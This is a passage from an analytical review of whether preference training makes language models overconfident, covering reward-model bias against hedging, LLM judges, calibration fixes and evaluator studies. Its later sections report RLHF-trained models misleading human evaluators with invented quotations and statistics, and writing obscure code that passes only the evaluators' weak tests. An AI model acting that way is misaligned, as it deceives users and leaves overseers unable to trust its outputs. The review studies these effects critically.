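This perfectly fair rater would reject 62% of the hedged answers. In Zhou and colleagues' direct comparisons, raters chose the plain text over the hedged one only about 52% to 55% of the time, depending on how one reads "9% less often". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because hedges in those older texts may have been less closely related to accuracy. But a difference in quality could easily explain the whole effect in the preference data, even if raters caught only some of the errors.

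To separate the effect of wording on ratings from the effect of quality, researchers have to add a hedge to an answer and change nothing else. Neither Hosking and colleagues' experiment nor the preference data does this. Two other lines of work do, but mostly with automated raters.

### Reward models and hedges

Reward models learn from raters' choices, so their scores should reflect any bias in those choices. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that had learned from the four sets of comparisons above. They gave it questions about capital cities and responses with various openings. Responses with plain openings scored an average of 4.03, those with strengthened openings 0.82 and those with hedged openings −1.86.

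These scores look like a severe penalty for hedging. Reward models usually turn a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If this one does the same, the difference of 5.9 between the average plain and hedged openings means the plain opening wins more than 99% of the time. The model learned from data in which hedged texts lost only slightly more often than they won, so something else must be contributing to the gap.

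Hedged openings probably scored low because the responses contained no answers. The model scored fragments such as "I think it's", with no city after them. "I'm not sure" can be a complete reply that doesn't answer the question, and a reward model should score such a reply low. Strengthened openings also scored 3.2 points below plain ones, a larger gap than the 2.7 points between strengthened and hedged openings. If the model simply gave higher scores to more certain wording, strengthened openings would have scored above plain ones.

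Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test with complete answers. They used four sets of questions and gave five reward models the same answers with two different openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The models included the one from OpenAssistant (called DeBERTa below, after the network it is built on) and several near the top of a public ranking. Leng and colleagues had already reported that reward models favour answers with high stated confidence scores.

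They also say that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and finally a plain wrong answer. The first two columns of figures below are for MMLU, one of the four sets, and the last is an average over all of them.

| Reward model | Scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without | Scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged |
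|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |

With complete answers, the OpenAssistant model had the mildest bias of the five. On MMLU, it scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher 62% of the time, compared with the 99% that its scores for openings with no answer attached imply. Most of the penalty in the 2023 test therefore probably came from the missing answers.

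The newer models had a much stronger bias against hedging, and answer quality can't explain it, because the hedged and unhedged versions gave the same answer. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. When the right answer was hedged, the five models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by about 23 points on average.

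The Skywork reward models mostly scored plain answers above hedged ones, even when they had ranked the answers incorrectly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain right answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time. The bias therefore varies with the questions as well as the model.

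Fein and colleagues then removed most of the penalty without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then subtracted the component in that direction from each answer's activations. Skywork-Llama-8B then scored hedged wrong answers on MMLU higher 47% of the time, up from 2.4%. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. If the penalty had helped the models recognise bad answers, removing it should have lowered that accuracy.

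The experiment used only one hedge, which also made each answer several words longer. Some of the newer models penalise length, and the experiment had no neutral phrase of the same length to test whether that mattered. The added length probably mattered little, because the length effects appeared when correct solutions grew from about 170 words to nearly 480.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched broadly for biases by having a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of possible ones. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. A preference for made-up content is a separate problem from a dislike of hedges, but training on scores from such a model could encourage both invented facts and confident wording. *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to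 stop reward models from favouring several attributes, including confidence, length and sycophancy.

These results don't show that human raters mark hedged answers down as much as the newer reward models do. A reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its training data or pick up a pattern from the language model it is built on. The Skywork models share a training pipeline, so their three similar results aren't independent evidence.

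### Language models as judges

Developers also prompt ordinary language models to grade answers as correct or incorrect, or to pick the better of two. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, all released in 2023 or 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common strengtheners or hedges to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The added words did not change whether an answer was correct.

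In the first task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. In the second, it saw an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the results for GPT-4's correct answers in the first task and for all pairs in the second.

| Judge | Accepted right answers, plain | Accepted right answers, hedged | Picked the right response, neither marked | Picked the right response, only it hedged |
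|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Four of the five judge models accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged, even though they were given the reference answer. All five were also worse at picking the correct response when only that response was hedged. Strengtheners, which express certainty, usually lowered scores too, but by less. Larger judges tended to be more robust, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on the first task, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged.

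Some hedges may have looked like refusals. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave an answer, so a judge could reasonably be unsure whether it counted as answering the question. Milder phrases such as "I think" would have been a cleaner test of judges' dislike of uncertainty.

The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. A developer who relied on that judge would have chosen the worse model because the better one's answers were hedged. These judges are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the bias persists in the newer reward models.

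The same paper includes a small test of human judges in which the wording of the answers varied but the content stayed the same. Nine people, three for each wording, judged 100 answers against a reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. The researchers conclude that human judges don't share the models' bias.

That conclusion is too broad, because these people had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. Raters who produce preference data usually have no answer key and choose the response they like better. The test shows that people can ignore a hedge when they know the correct answer. It also suggests that a reference answer would protect human raters from being swayed by hedges better than it protected most of the models.

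### Do raters often choose confident errors?

DeVilling (2025) makes a much stronger claim about human raters in *The Polite Liar*. He argues that training on human feedback produces models that are indifferent to truth, because raters reward confident fluency and penalise doubt. He claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one.

DeVilling's paper is a philosophical argument with no measurements of its own. For the claim that raters often sacrifice accuracy for confidence, he cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. That paper is about training models to summarise text, and it didn't compare hedged, accurate answers with confident, wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that hedged texts lost slightly more often than they won, but their counts don't show which texts were accurate, so they don't support the claim either. If raters often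 sacrificed accuracy for confidence, they would probably also have chosen strengthened texts more often than plain ones, but they chose the plain ones more often.

Hosking and colleagues' results make the claim more plausible. If crowdworkers report factual errors in only 2% of assertive answers when about 25% contain one, they will sometimes choose a confident wrong answer because they missed the error. That is different from knowingly preferring confidence to accuracy, and we don't know how often it happens in direct comparisons. None of these studies showed people a hedged right answer beside a confident wrong one without telling them which was right.

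When Fein and colleagues ran that comparison on reward models, DeVilling's claim largely held. On MMLU, the five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one between 43% and 69% of the time. Some of those errors come from misjudging which answer is correct rather than from penalizing hedging, since the models also make mistakes when neither answer is hedged.

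## Does preference training make models hedge less?

If a reward model scores unhedged answers above hedged ones, a language model trained on its scores should learn to hedge less. The best way to check is to compare the same model before and after preference training, but commercial developers rarely release both versions. Researchers have therefore either compared models that also differ in other ways or trained small open models themselves.

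### Comparisons from 2023

Zhou and colleagues gave their 2023 prompts to models from different stages of training. Three came from OpenAI: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning on example responses; and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions. The base models and text-davinci-002 produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models did the opposite. The researchers conclude that RLHF introduced the preference for strengtheners.

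The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is the most informative because both models could follow instructions. A base model only continues text, and 40 of the 49 prompts asked for some expression of certainty or doubt. Comparing a base model with a chat model therefore mixes a change in wording with a change in the ability to follow the prompt. The LLaMA-2 chat models had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the effects of the two. The evidence on RLHF alone comes from one pair of models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

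A trained model could use more strengtheners than hedges and still hedge more often than its base model, so a shift in the balance of markers doesn't show that hedging fell. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* found that base models produced significantly fewer epistemic markers than instruction-tuned ones on two sets of questions. The paper describes this as a difference in linguistic diversity, so it may have counted distinct phrases rather than how often the models used them.

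Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive to raters than Cohere's Command 52B. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality.

The two models differ in size, developer and training data, and the researchers say that the training details aren't directly comparable. Command 52B also isn't a model without preference training. One of the paper's tables labels it "No RLHF", but the text explains that Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using people's preferences. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.)

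Llama 2's answers also show that warning about harm is different from expressing doubt about a fact. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, the model warned that making the drink at home might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. Neither warning indicates how likely the recipe is to be right. Preference training could make a model warn more about harm while making it less likely to express doubt about a fact.

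### How a small bias can grow

Raters in the preference data only slightly favored plain texts, which won at most 54.5% of their comparisons with hedged ones. A model that reproduced the raters' choices at the same rate would hardly change its wording. But RLHF adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher, so even a slight preference can make it hedge much less.

In the standard setup, training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

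$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

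$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. For a hedged and a plain version of an answer, the rescaling cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{hedged})}{\pi^{*}(\text{plain})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

$\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two versions. Under the usual formula for turning reward gaps into win rates, a win rate of 54.5% corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.545/0.455)$, or about 0.18. Suppose the starting model hedges 30% of its answers:

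| Penalty β | Odds of hedging multiplied by | Answers hedged after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 6.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 1.2% |

Training exaggerates the raters' preference more when the penalty is smaller. At a penalty of 0.05, the model almost stops hedging, although raters chose the hedged text nearly half the time.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. They assume that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that a hedge lowers the reward by 0.18 on every answer, right or wrong. They also assume that raters disliked the hedge itself, but the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse in other ways. The result also depends on the win rate. If plain texts won only 52% of the time, the model would still hedge 16% of its answers at a penalty of 0.1 and 8% at 0.05.

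By the same reasoning, training should make both strengtheners and hedges rarer, because raters chose plain texts over strengthened ones about as often as over hedged ones. They also chose strengthened texts over hedged ones, so strengtheners should decline less than hedges. Strengtheners would then go from less common than hedges to more common, as Zhou and colleagues observed, but most answers would contain neither.

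### Stated confidence before and after training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a more easily measured form of confidence, a number from 0 to 10 that the model gives after its answer. They first compared two public models with versions from before preference training. One, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most often used in RLHF. The other, a Tulu 2 model with 7 billion, was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On six sets of questions, the preference-trained versions mostly gave numbers near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions gave a wider range.

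To find out why, the researchers took good and bad responses from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and added a random confidence number to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models tended to score the same response higher with a high number than with a low one, even if the response was bad. All the models had this bias, though its size varied. It was weaker without the opening instruction that asked for a confidence rating and explained the scale.

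Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, starting from versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Mistral's calibration error (ECE) did rise on five of the six sets when it answered directly, by less than 0.02 each time. But Llama's error fell on four sets when it answered directly and on five when it reasoned step by step.

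Accuracy explains much of this difference. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. The table shows these estimates for Llama's direct answers.

| Questions | Accuracy before PPO | Confidence before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
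| Science exams (SciQ) | 87% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41% | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Counting objects | 48% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 91% | 91% | 100% |

Ordinary PPO raised Llama's average stated confidence by only about one point, from 94% to 95%. Its average accuracy rose more, from 51% to 54%, so its calibration improved slightly.

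The prompts in ordinary PPO training never asked for a confidence number, so the reward model's bias could not directly affect the numbers Llama gave. For the run in the last column, the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama then gave the highest possible confidence almost every time. Its average AUC fell from only 0.55 before PPO to 0.51, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

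This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can pass to the language model, because the two runs differed only in the requests for confidence. The effect was much smaller for Mistral, whose average stated confidence on direct answers rose from about 95% to 97%. The initial penalty β was 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral, so the model with the weaker penalty shifted more, as expected from the formula. But Llama also had a learning rate five times as high and a different reward model, and either could explain the difference.

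The models gave these numbers on request, so the results don't show whether they hedged less in ordinary answers.

### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to remove the bias. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training before PPO begins. It uses copies of chosen and rejected responses with high and low confidence numbers, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\sigma(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l))+\ln\sigma(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h))\bigr]$$

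$R$ is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence numbers, and $\sigma$ turns a reward gap into a win probability. The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher when its stated confidence is high, and the second trains it to score the rejected response higher when its stated confidence is low.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence number from the response, gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

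$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

$s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2 in the main experiments. If a response scores one point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers its score by another 0.8 points, while one of 0.1 raises it by 0.8. For a response one point above average, the adjustments are reversed.

The table gives the calibration error for Llama's direct answers.

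| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
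| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

PPO-M and PPO-C both had a lower error than ordinary PPO on every set, averaging 0.37 and 0.33 compared with 0.41. The error was still large where the model was weakest. After PPO-C, Llama got 10% of the mathematics problems right when it answered directly, but its stated confidence still averaged about 91%.

The improvement came mostly from lower confidence scores overall, not from better separation of right and wrong answers. Llama's average AUC on these direct answers was 0.55 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. Separation did improve in some other tests, such as when Mistral reasoned step by step about science questions and its AUC rose from 0.58 with ordinary PPO to 0.70 with PPO-C.

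Neither method needs to know which answers are correct, so developers can use either on open-ended requests that have no answer key. But the raters' choices or the reward model's scores then have to stand in for correctness. If a wrong answer reads well enough to score above average, PPO-C rewards the model for stating high confidence in it. Crowdworkers overlook many factual errors in assertive text, so this could happen often.

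The changes had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. A larger $w$ in PPO-C improved calibration but slightly lowered scores on general tests, and combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

The researchers also adapted the idea behind PPO-M to DPO. This lowered a Mistral model's calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10 when the model answered directly. Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered the error to 0.21, so about two fifths of the improvement came from the extra training data.

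### Other reasons for sounding sure

Before any preference training, Llama's stated confidence averaged 94%, but only about half of its answers were correct. Preference training therefore did not cause most of its overconfidence.

One possible source of confident wording is the text used in pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that models imitate how people express uncertainty. People who answer factual questions in writing usually know the answer or have looked it up, and many who don't know write nothing. A model trained on such text could learn to answer without hedging even when it hasn't learned the fact.

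In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why a base model would make mistakes. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors and sometimes includes "I don't know".

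Supervised fine-tuning may add to the problem, because its examples typically show complete, helpful answers. A model that imitates them may learn to give complete answers even when it lacks the knowledge. However, the GPT model text-davinci-002 still used more hedges than strengtheners after supervised fine-tuning, which is some evidence that this doesn't explain strengtheners.

Preference training can also damage calibration when no rater has expressed a view about hedges. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. They built the DPO pairs without asking raters to compare styles. For classification tasks, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label. For mathematics and trivia, it was an empty string, representing a complete failure to answer. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence,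 while DPO made calibration worse, which raters' dislike of hedges can't explain. The likely cause is the training method, which keeps pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart even after the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows two families of open models through training. Zephyr goes from a base model to supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Tülu 3 adds a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right, so the reward doesn't depend on what raters like. At every stage, including this last one, the models' probabilities became more concentrated on their most likely first token.

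The paper attributes confident errors to unconstrained reward optimisation, but DPO is constrained by the same penalty β as in the formula above. The training stages also always come in the same order, so the results can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of training for longer. More concentrated probabilities needn't mean fewer hedges either, since a model can assign high probability to a hedge such as "I'm not sure".

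OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show a similar change in a large commercial model. GPT-4's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses.

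"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers who choose model versions by their scores on such tests will tend to choose the ones that guess.

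Right-or-wrong grading explains why models rarely decline to answer better than it explains why they rarely hedge. On a multiple-choice test, "I'm not sure, but I think it's B" can earn the same point as "B", so a model could hedge every guess without losing points. Kalai and colleagues say that this kind of grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, but that is only true if the grader rejects an answer because of its hedge. Language models used as judges sometimes do this, and four of the ten tests use them for at least some of their grading.

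Right-or-wrong grading can shape a model more directly when developers use it as the reward in training. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted self-corrections such as "wait", hedges such as "perhaps" and admissions such as "I don't know" in a model's written reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, greatly reduced self-corrections compared with the base model.

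A rival method that also rewarded calibration produced a model that corrected itself about as often as the base model, but hedged and admitted ignorance less often than either the base model or the GRPO model. Better calibration therefore doesn't always come with more hedging, at least in the reasoning. Users may read only the final answer, so these counts don't show how sure the model would sound to them.

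### Models that can express doubt when asked

Preference training doesn't seem to remove a model's ability to express doubt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that asking models for their confidence helped a great deal. They tested five models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and compared two kinds of confidence. For internal confidence, they usually sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. For verbalized confidence, they asked the model for a probability or for a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and turned the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

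The table shows GPT-4's calibration error.

| Source of confidence | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability after giving four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Chosen phrase | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

Every form of verbalized confidence was better calibrated than the sampled answers. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped most on the two harder sets, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. The phrases also did well, so a reader who understood them as people usually do could have judged GPT-4's accuracy on trivia fairly well. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2 70B Chat, whose phrases on trivia were worse calibrated than its sampled answers.

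Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with the models' internal probabilities, but didn't test verbalized confidence in the same models before RLHF. Their results therefore don't show that RLHF leaves it unharmed. RLHF may already have made the internal probabilities less well calibrated, as it generally did in their test of Llama 2 70B. Verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. GPT-4's stated probabilities on TruthfulQA, for example, were off by 0.35 on average.

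But the results are evidence against the idea that preference training simply teaches models to always sound certain. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in the same year could also express doubt, but they rarely did unless asked.

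## Does training on ratings make raters surer of wrong answers?

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by cues such as confident wording. The rater's confidence is then useful only while those cues appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Preference training can make those cues less reliable, because it rewards whatever raises the rating, whether or not the answer is right.

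### How a cue stops working

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and training changes its wording but not its accuracy:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with confident wording | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers with confident wording | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that a confident answer is right | 75% | 61% |
| Chance that any other answer is right | 33% | 43% |
| AUC of the wording | 0.70 | 0.525 |

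Out of 100 answers before training, 48 are confident and right and 16 are confident and wrong, so a confident answer is right 75% of the time. After training, 57 are confident and right and 36 are confident and wrong, so the rate falls to 61%. A rater who still expects confident answers to be right 75% of the time now overestimates their accuracy by 14 percentage points.

If this rater still gives the other answers a 33% chance, their average confidence rises from 50% to 71% in wrong answers but only from 67% to 73% in right ones. The rater has become much surer of wrong answers without becoming more careless.

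Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training makes a trait more common. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any trait that can be scored. In the notation used earlier for the RLHF optimum, with $g(y)$ equal to 1 for a confidently worded answer and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\bigl(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}$$

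The left side is the change in the share of confident answers. It is positive exactly when the starting model's confident answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other answers. Because training reweights every answer by the same rule, the result also holds within the wrong answers alone. Confident wording therefore becomes more common among wrong answers if confident errors have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than hedged errors. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested mostly scored errors higher without a hedge.

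The example doesn't depend much on its exact numbers. If confident wording earns the same bonus on right and wrong answers, training multiplies the odds of confident wording by the same factor in both groups. A factor of 13.5 raises the share of wrong answers that are worded confidently from 40% to 90%, and the share of right answers from 80% to 98%. Confident answers are then right 62% of the time, and the AUC is 0.54. Unconfident answers are right only 21% of the time, so a hedge is a stronger warning than before, but it appears on just 5% of answers.

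The argument has two limits. First, the shift is small if the starting model hardly varies in the trait, as Shapira and colleagues point out. A model that rarely hedged before training has little useful hedging to lose. Second, training can make a model more accurate. If accuracy in the example rose to 74%, trusting confident answers at 75% would be justified again, although the wording would still be almost useless for telling which answers were wrong.

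### Evaluators before and after RLHF

The most direct evidence on real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people to judge the outputs of small models before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 per problem on average).

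For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was a fair imitation of how evaluators checked code, since evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

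Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes per answer, while the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code. None of the evaluators knew which version of the model had produced an output. The researchers had hired 65 people and dropped 20 after a trial, including some who agreed blindly with the model, so those who remained were probably more careful than typical raters.

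| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed overall, and in the Chatbot Arena run it fell by 1.8 points.

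Nearly all the extra approval in that run went to wrong answers. As a share of all answers, accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points and accepted right answers by only 0.1. These figures can be calculated from the changes in approval (+9.4), evaluator error (+7.4) and correctness (−1.8), because approvals include both right and wrong answers, and errors are either wrong answers accepted or right ones rejected. Assuming correctness stayed level in programming, the same calculation gives a rise of about 14 points in accepted wrong answers and no rise in accepted right ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones.

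The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

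Wen and colleagues also recorded evaluators' confidence, in five steps from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, evaluators marked more of its wrong answers on the reading task as correct with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn against treating the numbers as true probabilities.

The figures can't show how well calibrated the evaluators were, because neither task paid them to report their confidence accurately. In the programming task, a judgment at 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one at 75% earned $4 or $2. Claiming 100% therefore paid more on average than claiming 75% for anyone with better than a one-in-six chance of being right. In the reading task, pay didn't depend on stated confidence. The shift towards higher confidence in wrong answers is still informative,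 since the incentives were the same for both versions of the model.

### Better arguments and harder code

Confident wording can't explain the programming result, because the evaluators were judging code rather than prose. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

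In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers better. On a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals could do, both versions of the model chose the same wrong answer and began with "I think Answer B is right". The untrained version then gave a vague argument about publishers saving money, while the trained version supplied invented quotations with figures in the billions. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the untrained model switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong one.

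The marker in the open-access example was identical before and after training, so it can't have caused the difference. Wen and colleagues did not count markers across all the answers, so a change in tone may have contributed in other answers. Invented figures also make an answer sound authoritative, which makes content and tone hard to separate. But adding "I'm not sure" to the trained model's answer would not have removed the false evidence.

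### Was the training realistic?

The reading experiment has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passages at all. A model trained this way can't learn to choose the right answer, and the reward model can't penalise invented evidence, so the model can learn little except persuasive guessing.

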